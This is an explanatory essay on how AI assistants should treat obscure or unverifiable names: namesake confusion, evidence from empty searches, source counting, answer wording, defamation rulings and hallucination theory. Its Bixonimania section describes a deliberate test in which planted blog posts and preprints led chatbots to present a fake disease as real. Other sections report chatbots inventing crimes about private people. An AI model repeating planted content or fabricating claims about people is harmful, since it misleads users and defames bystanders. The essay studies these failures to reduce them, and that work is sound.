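A language model can do the matching itself. GENRE, an early example, writes out the title of the matching entry instead of comparing vectors. On Zhu and colleagues' dataset, it correctly returned NIL for 63% of unmatched mentions, compared with 89% for the best version of BLINK. An assistant with a search tool does something similar when it decides which results concern the user's question. Its instructions can include a NIL option, such as allowing it to answer that none of the results match.

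In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models an option of this kind in October 2026. They took 995 people with heavily visited Wikipedia pages and created up to four names for each. One shared the famous person's first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated made-up name from the same region. Wang and Song asked the models, which had no search tool, whether they knew a specific real person with exactly that name, and told them not to guess.

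| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the famous person | 92.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Claimed to know an unrelated made-up name | 5.1% | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Mapped a near-miss name to the famous person | 66.0% | 95.3% | 79.2% |

Two of the models claimed to know someone behind 14–20% of the made-up names. Scores for Li and Shi's fictional people were 2% or less, but their test required a true, specific fact, while this one required only a claim of recognition. Wang and Song removed a made-up name only if it belonged to someone whose Wikidata entry linked to at least ten pages on Wikipedia and its sister sites, so a few of the remaining names may belong to minor public figures whom the models do know.

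The near-miss figures are less alarming than they look, because the instructions asked the models to name any known person whose name closely resembled an unfamiliar one. A model that did this had not necessarily confused the two people. An assistant could use the same ability to ask whether the user has misspelled a name.

A second experiment is better evidence of mistaken identity. Wang and Song wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave those people famous names, and asked the models to label each person's occupation, age and country using only the text. One text described a Sheryl Crow only as someone who enjoyed walking and grew vegetables, and GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her an entertainer, like the singer. Across the texts that left out these details, the model supplied the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time, the age bracket 14.9% and the country 6.8%. It did this for about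 1% of the near misses, and never for the unrelated made-up names or for names that shared only a first name or surname. Claude and Gemini never did it for any name.

None of the models made this mistake when the text contradicted what they knew. If it described someone with a film star's name as a plumber in Winnipeg, they never answered "actor". The danger is therefore greatest when the source gives little more than a name, as a list of contributors does. The error is also hard to catch, because 98.6% of the specific labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied without support from the text were true of the famous person. Anyone checking those labels against an encyclopedia would find them correct.

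Instructions can make the problem worse. Promising a bonus for specific answers raised the occupation figure from 17.0% to 29.3%. Warning that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place raised it to 25.7%. Wang and Song suggest that a model which equates quality with factual accuracy will respond to such a warning by using what it remembers. Telling a model to "be accurate" may therefore do harm unless it is also told that its answers must rest on the source.

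Adding one sentence reduced all three figures to zero. The sentence warned that the person might share a name with a well-known public figure and told the model to label only what the text stated. But it also made GPT-5.6 Luna worse at labelling gender even when the text made it clear, with accuracy falling from 85.9% to 77.7%. Replacing the name with a placeholder also worked, without this loss of accuracy, but an assistant can't hide the name it is trying to look up.

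A namesake may still have some influence on a model that avoids false labels. Gemini supplied none of the famous people's details, yet when Wang and Song asked it to rate job applicants from notes about their hobbies, a famous name raised an applicant's leadership rating by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale. For a bare name, an assistant should accept a record only if some other detail, such as a town, an employer or a date, connects it to the user's source, and no detail rules it out.

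### How much an empty search shows

A search that finds no record is stronger evidence that the thing doesn't exist if the source lists most things of that kind. Suppose someone looks up 200 names in a register, and only 100 of them belong to real firms. If the register lists 90% of real firms, it will miss 10 of these. The search will then return nothing for 110 names, including the 100 that belong to no real firm, so a name with no result still has a 9% chance of belonging to a real one. If the register lists only 30% of real firms, it will miss 70, and the chance rises to 70 in 170, or 41%.

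The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the thing exists, and let c be the probability that the search would find it if it did. Assuming the search never finds things that don't exist,

P(exists | no result) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the probability that the thing exists and the search misses it. The denominator adds the probability that the thing doesn't exist. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because an empty search multiplies the odds that the thing exists by 1 − c.

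The starting probability that the entity was real matters as much as the coverage. Even odds might suit a name of unknown origin, but they are too low for a firm listed in a trade directory, since most such firms were real.

| Probability before the search | After no result, 90% coverage | After no result, 30% coverage | After no result, no coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 41% | 50% |
| 80% | 29% | 74% | 80% |
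| 95% | 66% | 93% | 95% |

If the directory makes it 95% likely that Tolley & Marsh existed, the firm still more likely than not existed even when a search of an excellent register finds nothing. The last column is more accurate for a small partnership that the law did not require to register, so an empty search is almost no evidence against its existence.

The coverage figure has to be for entities of the same kind as the one being looked up. A business database might list 90% of all firms but only 30% of two-member partnerships, so the figure for Tolley & Marsh would be 30%. A search can also miss a firm that is listed. If a register lists 90% of such firms, but misspellings and scanning errors hide one in five of its entries, the chance of finding a real firm is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Starting from even odds, an empty search then leaves a 22% chance that the firm existed, compared with 9% if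 the search found every listed firm.

Nobody knows these percentages exactly for most sources. Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh notes that no global register of published plant names exists, so there is no complete list to compare a botanical source with, and a correctly published name may be missing from every public database. Rough figures are still useful for judging whether an empty result should change the answer a lot or hardly at all.

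Searching a second source helps only if it could contain things that the first one misses. If a thing is as likely to exist as not, and two independent sources each cover 30% of real cases, finding nothing in the first lowers the chance that it exists to 41%, and finding nothing in the second lowers it to 33%. If the second source is a copy of the first, the chance stays at 41%, so an assistant that searches five websites built from the same database gets no more evidence than it would from searching one.

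### Bixonimania

The calculation assumed that searches never find things that don't exist. If they sometimes do, finding the name multiplies the odds that the thing exists by c/f, where f is the probability that the source would contain the name if the thing did not exist. If a source lists 30% of real things and 1% of false ones, a match multiplies the odds by 30, which turns even odds into a probability of 97%. But if somebody has planted the name, the source is at least as likely to contain it as the name of something real, so a match is no evidence that the thing exists.

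Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted a name in this way. She taught medical and psychology students about language models, and few of them understood where the models' information came from. As she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she wanted a case she could trace from the first loose mention of a disease to a chatbot's answer. She invented bixonimania, a condition in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. She also invented a researcher and a university to make the disease seem more credible.

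In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and then two papers on a preprint server, a website for research that no reviewers have checked. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), went online on 26 April. It put the condition's prevalence at about 1 in 90,000 and described a program that detected it with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), followed on 6 May and reported a randomised trial of blue light.

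Anyone who read the papers had plenty of warning. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals" and divided them into skin types that included Q and Z, which are not on the scale dermatologists use. Its "blue light" had wavelengths of 500–700 nanometres, which are mostly green to red. The funding came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

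Chatbots began describing the disease as real almost immediately. *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several of the chatbots' answers from that report. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said it was caused by too much exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

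When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, a chatbot would first suggest ordinary explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. That order is fairly sensible for a condition with an invented prevalence of 1 in 90,000, but the chatbot was wrong to treat the condition as a possibility at all.

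She had designed the experiment to show how text from the web enters a model's training data, but the dates suggest that the earliest answers came from web search. The first preprint appeared only in the last week of April, and companies normally need months to train and release a new model. Copilot and Gemini probably found the blog posts or the new preprint online and summarised them. If so, they could have read the warnings too.

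People made the same mistake. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes, called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the fake trial. The medical journal *Cureus* published the study in November 2024. Osmanovic Thunström believes its publication made chatbots more confident, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned the disease. That is plausible, but she gives no figures from before and after publication.

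The journal retracted the study on 30 March 2026. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and notes that the authors disagree with the decision. The preprint server withdrew the fake trial on 10 April, shortly after *Nature*'s report. Its page, now titled *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), attributes the withdrawal to "fabricated and non-authentic content". For almost two years before that, a search could find the disease in a preprint with no withdrawal notice. A search now also finds articles about the hoax, and several chatbots now give corrected answers.

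The experiment shows that a few planted pages can be enough to mislead a chatbot, but a single case cannot show how often this would work, and the published accounts do not report how often each chatbot was wrong. The name was an easy target because it was new and had no other meaning, so no genuine pages competed with the planted ones. Bare names are vulnerable for the same reason. If the only record of Tolley & Marsh is one line in a directory, a single invented history of the firm could become the main search result.

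A similar mistake happened outside chatbot experiments. In August 2025 the journal *Medicine* retracted a report of a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that a satirical 2015 paper had described a condition with the same name, "ectopia cordis interna", and that critics believed the new report had copied that paper's images.

### Plant names that software invented

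A false name can enter the record by accident. Botanists at the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh, who help run a worldwide list of plant names, found an online discussion about exchanging seeds of a supposedly new poppy species, *Meconopsis jiajinshanensis*. They traced the name to a Chinese botanical website, which gave the plant's correct scientific name, *Meconopsis balangensis* var. *atrata*. Google's automatic translation had turned the plant's Chinese common name into something that looked like Latin, and gardeners had begun to use it.

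The poppy is real, but botanists know it under another name. An assistant would be wrong to conclude that the plant does not exist because it found no scientific record of *Meconopsis jiajinshanensis*, or to accept the seed growers' posts as proof of a new species. The best answer would explain where the name came from and give the correct one.

The botanists call such inventions "zombie names" because they keep coming back after someone has shown that they are false. The botanists keep these names in the database with a warning attached, because if they deleted one, the next person to come across it would have to investigate it again. A match in a good database can therefore be evidence against a name, so an assistant has to read the entry, not just check that it exists.

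They also gave an early version of ChatGPT the English names of thirty British plants and asked for the scientific names. It made up more than half of its answers, even after they told it not to. For Beacons Hawkweed it gave *Hieracium beaconsense*, which has never existed, and a search would probably have exposed this. But for Wide-stalked Dandelion it gave *Taraxacum platycarpum*, apparently by translating "wide" into Greek, which happens to be the name of a real dandelion from Japan and Korea. A search would confirm that the name exists, but it belongs to a different plant.

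The botanists stress that this was not a serious assessment, and the model is now very old, but the coincidence could still happen with a newer one. Thousands of dandelions and hawkweeds have scientific names, so a plausible guess has a good chance of matching one, just as an invented "Edward Tolley" may well match some Victorian. If the assistant produced the name itself, finding a record of it doesn't show that the assistant was right. The record also has to connect the name with the plant or firm in the question.

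### Counting independent sources

Someone who looked up bixonimania in early 2025 could have found two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article, all of which traced back to one team in Gothenburg. The fake trial's reference list seemed to offer more, including two papers from 2023 with "bixonimania" in their titles. The team only began to circulate the name in 2024, so it must have invented those papers too.

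Suppose that a source is ten times as likely to mention a real condition as an invented one, so that c/f = 10. One source raises even odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. Two independent sources raise them to 10 × 10 = 100 to 1, or 99%, and five raise them to 100,000 to 1. This multiplication is valid only if each source would have been just as likely to contain the name whether or not the others did. If four of the five copied the first, they add nothing, and the odds are still 10 to 1 rather than 100,000 to 1.

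An assistant should therefore count origins instead of pages:

1. Find out where each page got its information, following citations back as far as possible.
2. Count all pages that lead back to the same origin as one source.
3. If a page gives no origin and adds nothing to an earlier page, assume that it copied the earlier page.
4. Count the sources for each claim separately.

An extra detail is some evidence that a page wasn't just copied, but only if its author could have known that detail. Izgubljenovic and colleagues gave a prevalence that the blog posts may have lacked, but they were part of the same hoax. The third step will sometimes be too strict, because two people can independently record the same small fact. That error usually does less harm than the opposite one, because it makes the assistant too cautious about a real thing rather than too confident about a false one.

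*Love's Labour's Won* has good support under this rule. The bookseller Christopher Hunt had no obvious reason to copy the title from Francis Meres's book into his accounts, so the two men probably count as separate sources for it. Neither describes the plot, so there are no sources for that.

For Tolley & Marsh, an 1888 edition of the same directory would add little if the publisher had reprinted the old entry. An 1889 newspaper report of a fire at the firm's ropewalk would be a second source for its existence, and would show that it was still remembered, and perhaps still trading, two years after the original entry. There would still be no source for its founding date.

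## Writing the answer

After searching for Tolley & Marsh, an assistant has one line from a directory and perhaps a few pages about other firms. Its wording can still mislead the user. The modest-sounding "No founding date is known" is a claim about every archive in the country, when the assistant may have looked at only five websites.

### The order of the answer

A good answer covers five things, usually in this order:

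1. where the name occurs, with the source and its date
2. what the source records about the bearer
3. what the name's form or context suggests, marked as an inference
4. what the assistant could not find
5. where the user might look next

Someone who asked for a date wants to hear about the date, so a short sentence from item 4 can open the answer. Inferences should still come after the evidence. A reader who is first told that Tolley & Marsh was "a two-man partnership" will take the directory entry as confirmation, although the entry gives only a name and a trade.

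For the rope-makers, everything fits into a short paragraph:

> I couldn't find a founding date for Tolley & Marsh. The only mention I found is in an 1887 trade directory, under rope-makers, so the firm was probably trading by then. The name suggests that two people called Tolley and Marsh started it, but I found nothing to confirm that. Earlier editions of the directory might show when the entry first appeared.

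Assistants can easily get the last item wrong. "Local archives may have more information" is true of almost any firm, so it doesn't help the user. "See the Tolley & Marsh papers at the county record office" would help if the papers existed, but an assistant can invent an archive as easily as it can invent a founder. It should name a particular collection only if it has found a catalogue entry for that collection. Otherwise it can name a kind of record and explain what that record could settle. For example, an entry in the 1881 edition would suggest that the firm was trading six years earlier than the user can now show.

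### What the form of a name can support

The form of a name is good evidence when a rule governs it. Zoologists must end the name of an animal family in *-idae*, so an animal name with that ending almost certainly stands for a family. British law restricts the use of "Limited", so a firm with that word in its name was probably a registered company. "Tolley & Marsh" follows only the custom of naming a firm after its founders. Two people with those surnames probably started the firm, but a buyer could have kept the name, so both may have been dead by 1887.

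Names can also preserve mistakes. *Scilla peruviana* is a Mediterranean plant, despite its name. An assistant that knew only the name could reasonably say that the name suggests a link with Peru, but not that the plant grows there.

An inference from a name's form should hold for any name of the same form. "Two partners" is a fair guess about any firm called "A & B", but "Edward Tolley" is not, because nothing in the form points to an Edward. The assistant should also give the basis for the inference, as in "the name suggests two partners", so that readers can judge the evidence. If it writes only "there were probably two partners", readers can't tell whether the claim rests on a document they haven't seen.

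An assistant should guess less from a person's name than from other names. A name may suggest someone's sex, nationality or religion, but such guesses are often wrong and can offend or harm the person. They also rarely answer the user's question, so the assistant should leave them out and write "they" if it has no source for a pronoun.

### What each denial requires

"I don't know", "no record is known" and "it doesn't exist" are claims about different things, so they need different evidence.

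| Wording | What the claim is about | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | The assistant | It tried to recall the answer and failed | Martin Monperrus, for a model that recalls nothing of him |
| "I found no record in this source" | One source | A search of that source under the likely spellings | Tolley & Marsh in the 1891 directory |
| "No record is known" | Everything that specialists have examined | A specialist's statement, or a search of all the places where a record would probably be | The text of *Love's Labour's Won* |
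| "It doesn't exist" | The world | Proof that the name began as a mistake or an invention, or a complete list that omits it | Bixonimania |

The second row is often the right choice for an assistant with a search tool. It is more informative than "I don't know", and the user can check it or try another source.

Assistants can also claim too little. Suppose a patient asks about bixonimania and the assistant finds Osmanovic Thunström's account of how she invented it. If the assistant then answers "I'm not familiar with that condition", it leaves out what the patient most needs to know, which is that the condition is made up. Similarly, if someone asks who Elizabeth I's husband was, "I don't know" would be a poor answer because she never married.

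### Questions that take the bearer for granted

"When was Tolley & Marsh founded?" presupposes that a firm of that name existed. Linguists recognise a presupposition partly by whether it survives denial. "Tolley & Marsh was founded in 1862" and "Tolley & Marsh was not founded in 1862" both presuppose that the firm existed, and so does "I don't know when Tolley & Marsh was founded". An assistant can therefore abstain and still confirm a false premise, so a test has to check abstentions for false claims.

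The assistant should address the premise before the requested fact, in as few words as the evidence allows. If the premise has good support, the assistant can just cite the source. If the search has found no evidence for or against it, "I can't find a condition called that, so I can't tell you who discovered it" answers the question without accepting that the condition exists. If the evidence contradicts the premise, the correction should come first: "Bixonimania is a hoax from 2024, so nobody discovered it."

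Sometimes the user supplies the evidence, for example by mentioning that a great-grandfather worked for Tolley & Marsh in 1902. The assistant has no reason to dispute this, but it shouldn't present it as something it found. It could write, "If he worked there in 1902, the firm lasted at least fifteen years after the directory entry," which uses the information and makes clear that it came from the user.

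### Four pairs of answers

The worm, the company and the engineer in these examples are invented. The play is real.

Suppose an 1880 list names a tapeworm *Bothriocephalus tolleyi* and records where the specimen came from but does not describe it. A user asks what the worm looks like.

| Faulty answer | Better answer |
|---|---|
| *Bothriocephalus tolleyi* is a slender white tapeworm up to 30 cm long, with two grooves on its head. As a *nomen nudum*, it is otherwise unknown to science. | I couldn't find a description of this worm. An 1880 list names it and records that the specimen came from a cod landed at Hull and went to a museum there. Without a description, the name in that list is a *nomen nudum*. Worms in the genus *Bothriocephalus* have two grooves on the head, so this one may have had them too, if the author chose the right genus. The museum may still have the specimen, and someone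 may have described the worm later, perhaps under another name. |

The grooves in the faulty answer are a reasonable inference from the genus, but the colour and length have no source. The answer states all three in the same way, so a reader can't tell the inference from the unsourced details. It also treats *nomen nudum* as a measure of what biologists know about the animal. The better answer keeps the host and the harbour, which a more cautious assistant might have dropped because of the label.

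For the lost play, the user asks how *Love's Labour's Won* ends.

| Faulty answer | Better answer |
|---|---|
| The four couples reunite after their year apart and marry in a joint ceremony. Shakespeare's text is lost, but scholars agree that it completed the story of *Love's Labour's Lost*. | Nobody knows, because no text survives under that title. Francis Meres listed it among Shakespeare's comedies in 1598, and a bookseller, Christopher Hunt, listed it in 1603. The title suggests a sequel to *Love's Labour's Lost*, in which case the couples may have reunited, but that is a guess. It was probably a separate play, though it could be another name for a surviving comedy. The Lost Plays Database collects evidence about plays like this. If you've read a plot summary, it may describe *Much Ado About Nothing*, which the Royal Shakespeare Company staged under this title in 2014. |

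"Nobody knows" is fair for this play because scholars have long searched for it, but it would be too strong for the rope-makers, whom few people have ever looked for. The faulty answer calls the text lost but still describes the ending. It also cites an invented scholarly consensus, which is harder to check than an invented date because no scholars are named.

A question can also contain the error. Suppose a user asks why Harlow Vane Instruments Ltd went bankrupt, but the register shows only that the company was dissolved.

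| Faulty answer | Better answer |
|---|---|
| Harlow Vane Instruments went bankrupt in 2014 after cheaper imports undercut its range of laboratory gauges. | I found no evidence that it went bankrupt. Companies House lists the company as incorporated in 1998 and dissolved in 2014, after the registrar struck it off. That can happen when a company stops filing documents, whether or not it owes money. The name suggests that it made or sold instruments, but I couldn't confirm this. *The Gazette*, which publishes official notices, would be the place to look for signs of insolvency. |

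The year in the faulty answer is correct, and a user who checks it against the register will probably trust the rest. The better answer corrects "bankrupt" without claiming that the company was solvent, because the assistant has no evidence of that either.

In the last case, Dana Okell's name appears once, among several hundred contributors to a software project's 2025 report. A user asks who Dana Okell is.

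| Faulty answer | Better answer |
|---|---|
| Dana Okell is a machine-learning engineer who studied at Stanford. She led the project's evaluation team after several years at Google. | The only mention I found that fits is in the project's 2025 report, which lists Dana Okell as a contributor under "Evaluation". That suggests some work on testing, but I can't tell what they did or whether they were an employee. I found other people with the same name, but nothing that connects them with the project. If you want to ask about the work, the report has a contact address. |

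Only "evaluation" comes from the list. "Led", "she", Stanford and Google make the answer sound like a normal professional biography. The better answer mentions the namesakes without describing them, because the user might attribute their details to this person. It also directs the user to the project rather than to pages that collect people's addresses, because a credit in a report doesn't justify helping a stranger find someone's home.

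### Invented facts about private people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office, asked ChatGPT who he was. The reply described a man from Trondheim who had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. According to *Complaint* (2025), which the Vienna privacy group noyb filed on his behalf, nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story is close to a real one in his family.

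These true details made the invented ones more harmful. They identified Holmen, so a neighbour who read the answer could not assume it was about another man with the same name. They also made ChatGPT look well informed. Suppose the neighbour initially thinks ChatGPT is as likely to have real information about Holmen as to be guessing, that a guess would get both the town and the number of sons right one time in fifty, and that real information would always get them right. Once the neighbour sees that both are right, the odds that ChatGPT has real information become 50 to 1, or about 98%. That reasoning may be sound for the town and the sons, but it does not extend to the murders, because a model can recall one detail and make up the next.

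The model may have guessed the details rather than learned them. A Norwegian name makes a large Norwegian city a fair guess, and the number of sons could be a coincidence. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports Holmen's remark that ChatGPT got the age gap roughly right, which suggested that it held some accurate information about him, but the neighbour would be misled whether the details were learned or guessed.

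A private person also has less protection after a chatbot makes a false claim about them. When a chatbot invents a crime for a famous politician, a reader can find thousands of pages about the politician that don't mention it. A search for someone like Holmen would have found little, and a reader might assume it had missed the crime. The person may never learn what a chatbot has told someone else.

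An assistant should check what role a source gives a person, not only whether the person's name appears alongside a crime. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes an earlier case in which ChatGPT presented a court reporter as a criminal, mixing him up with the cases he had covered. His name presumably appeared beside those crimes because he wrote the articles about them.

noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model so that it produced accurate results about Holmen, and temporarily limit its use of his data. It also suggested a fine. The claim rests on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. OpenAI told the BBC that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT. Later versions can search the web, and by the time of heise's report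 ChatGPT no longer told the story.

noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing it. Ireland's regulator now leads the investigation, although noyb had argued that OpenAI's Dublin office had no real control over the model and that Norway should handle the complaint.

Holmen no longer exists only as a name, because his complaint made the news. If a user asks about him today, the answer should begin with the fact that ChatGPT falsely described him as a murderer and that he complained. It doesn't need to repeat the details about the children. If the answer opened with the false story and corrected it two sentences later, a skimming reader could come away believing it.

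### Warnings and the Walters ruling

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights commentator, sued OpenAI in Georgia, and one issue in the case was whether such a warning is enough. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and the summary falsely described Walters as accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025.

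In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman gives three separate grounds for the decision. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things, had seen the warnings and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's information. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent or, under the stricter standard for public figures, that it had known the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. Riehl had established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

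The ruling is weak support for relying on a general warning, because Riehl was an unusually well-prepared reader and Holmen's neighbours might not be. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that as users come to trust AI more, it will become harder to argue that they don't take its outputs as fact. Tedone also notes that a similar claim could fail in England for a different reason: a claimant there must show serious harm, which is difficult if the only reader didn't believe the statement.

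Tedone's July 2026 review mentions no appeal. The same month, a Delaware court declined to follow the Walters ruling at an early stage of another case. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with claims that Google's chatbot had falsely linked him to sexual assault. In the opinion, published by Delaware Courts, Adams explained that the Georgia court had ruled only after the parties had gathered evidence, including evidence of which warnings the reader saw. She did not yet decide what effect Google's warnings had. The ruling also does not settle whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted for this motion only that it can.

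Specific figures can be tempting to believe. Part of Starbuck's evidence is alleged output from Google's AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams wouldn't dismiss the figure without evidence about what the system could track, and at that stage of the case she had to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favour. Outside a courtroom, a chatbot's precise statistic about its own past conversations deserves the same suspicion as an unsourced founding date.

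The main weakness of a general warning is that it applies equally to every sentence. It would have cast as much doubt on Holmen's home town as on the murders. "I found no source for this" shows the reader which statement to doubt, but the assistant should leave out an unsourced accusation against a private person altogether.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model. Its rule of thumb is to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does. By that rule, a guess at a founding date needs a clearer warning if the user plans to put it on a plaque than if the user is curious.

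The first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't specify how likely a guess must be to be right before it is worth making, so developers have to choose that threshold in training.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update of 18 August 2026 that clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The word "unsupported" matters for bare names because usually nobody can confirm or refute a premise such as the existence of a firm listed once in 1887.

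Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be calibrated, which means acknowledging uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. A model that states an invented founding date as fact breaks this rule, even if it has nothing that amounts to an intention to deceive and so isn't lying. The honesty rules apply only to sincere statements, so Claude may make up a founder for Tolley & Marsh if a novelist asks for one.

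These documents set out what the companies want, but models may not comply. OpenAI has begun to test how well models follow its Model Spec, whose rules include honesty and factuality, using a set of tests presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

### Abstaining or offering a hedged guess

People who favour abstention worry that anyone who repeats a model's guess can easily leave out the caveat. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reported that Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". A noyb lawyer, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, similarly argued that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that it may be untrue.

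The case against general abstention is that it suppresses many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that answers every question and gets 25% wrong. Its confidence scores are right on average, but many correct and incorrect answers receive similar scores. To reduce the error rate to 5% by abstaining when confidence is low, the model must withhold 52% of its correct answers. On 1,000 questions, that is about 390 of its 750 correct answers.

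The share of correct answers the model loses depends on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The simulated score had an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.85, the top of the usual range that Yona and colleagues found in published results, the model would still lose about 28% of its correct answers. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC is about 0.95 or higher.

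Under a proposal called faithful uncertainty, the model's wording reflects how likely it would be to give a conflicting answer if asked again. "I'm confident" should mean that it would probably repeat the answer, and "I'm not sure" that it might well give a different one. If 100 answers each have a 60% chance of being right, abstaining on all of them avoids about 40 errors but loses about 60 correct answers. If the model hedges honestly instead, users get all 100 and know that they need to check them.

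If a model hedges every answer in the same way, users can't tell the safe answers from the risky ones. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of its own confidence. Such a model would appear suitably cautious about Tolley & Marsh, but it would hedge just as much about an obscure chemist whose birthplace it could reliably give.

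Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can hedge a single date or line of code without hedging the rest of the answer. They accept that better ways of reading a model's internal activity may help separate true answers from false ones, but doubt that any method will work for every obscure fact.

Their argument is weaker for bare names, because the name alone can prompt the same stock answer every time, as seems to have happened when Brzezinka's models were asked about fabricated athletes. A model that always called Tolley & Marsh a "family firm" could say so confidently and accurately reflect its own state without having any source for the claim.

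Second, abstaining loses far fewer correct answers when the model has nothing to recall. The 52% loss comes from a mixture of questions, most of which the simulated model could answer. If a model spreads its guesses for the founding date over forty years and gives the most likely year a 5% chance, withholding that year loses one correct answer for every twenty such questions. Brzezinka's measures also separated famous names from obscure ones almost perfectly, so a model could often identify these cases easily. But that test left out moderately well-known names, for which a hedged guess is most likely to be useful.

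An assistant can write "probably by 1887" instead of guessing "possibly 1862" or saying nothing. This is less precise than a year, but it rests on the directory and is very likely to be true. The user loses no reliable information, because the assistant had no reliable exact year to give. A genealogist can build on that answer, whereas "possibly 1862" might send them through the wrong decade of records.

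The choice should also depend on how much harm a wrong guess could do. If a model is 60% sure where a retired footballer was born, telling the user so is helpful, and a mistake will probably waste only a few minutes of checking. The same confidence doesn't justify telling someone that a neighbour may have a criminal record. The user can check or ignore the guess, but a mistake would mostly harm the neighbour, who never saw the hedge.

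## Training models not to add invented facts

An assistant that writes "probably by 1887" has learned to claim only what its evidence supports. Pretraining, the first stage of training, doesn't teach this, because the model only learns to predict text. Developers then train the resulting base model with sample answers and rewards, and they can use these to discourage invented facts.

### Facts that appear only once

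A model can work out facts that follow a rule, such as the sum of two new numbers, but it can't work out a person's birthday that its training text never gives, because birthdays follow no rule. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain conditions, a base model must invent facts of this kind at a minimum rate, even if its training text contains no errors. That rate is close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the text.

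Facts that a text states only once can be used to estimate how many facts it is missing. Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't cover that person. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new statements from the same source will give birthdays that aren't in the text. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. A base model that imitates its training text will state birthdays for little-known people about as often as the text does, and will have to guess many of them.

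Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the examples answer exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. Suppose the questions ask for birthdays, there are a billion examples, and s is 20%. Each question has 364 possible wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points, and the third term is also about 0.5 points. If δ is zero, the model gives wrong answers at least 19% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term would be about 90 points, and the bound would be negative and therefore uninformative.

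The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model gives answers it rates as fairly likely with how often those answers occur in the training text. If these frequencies differ, the model could predict the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down, so pretraining tends to close the gap.

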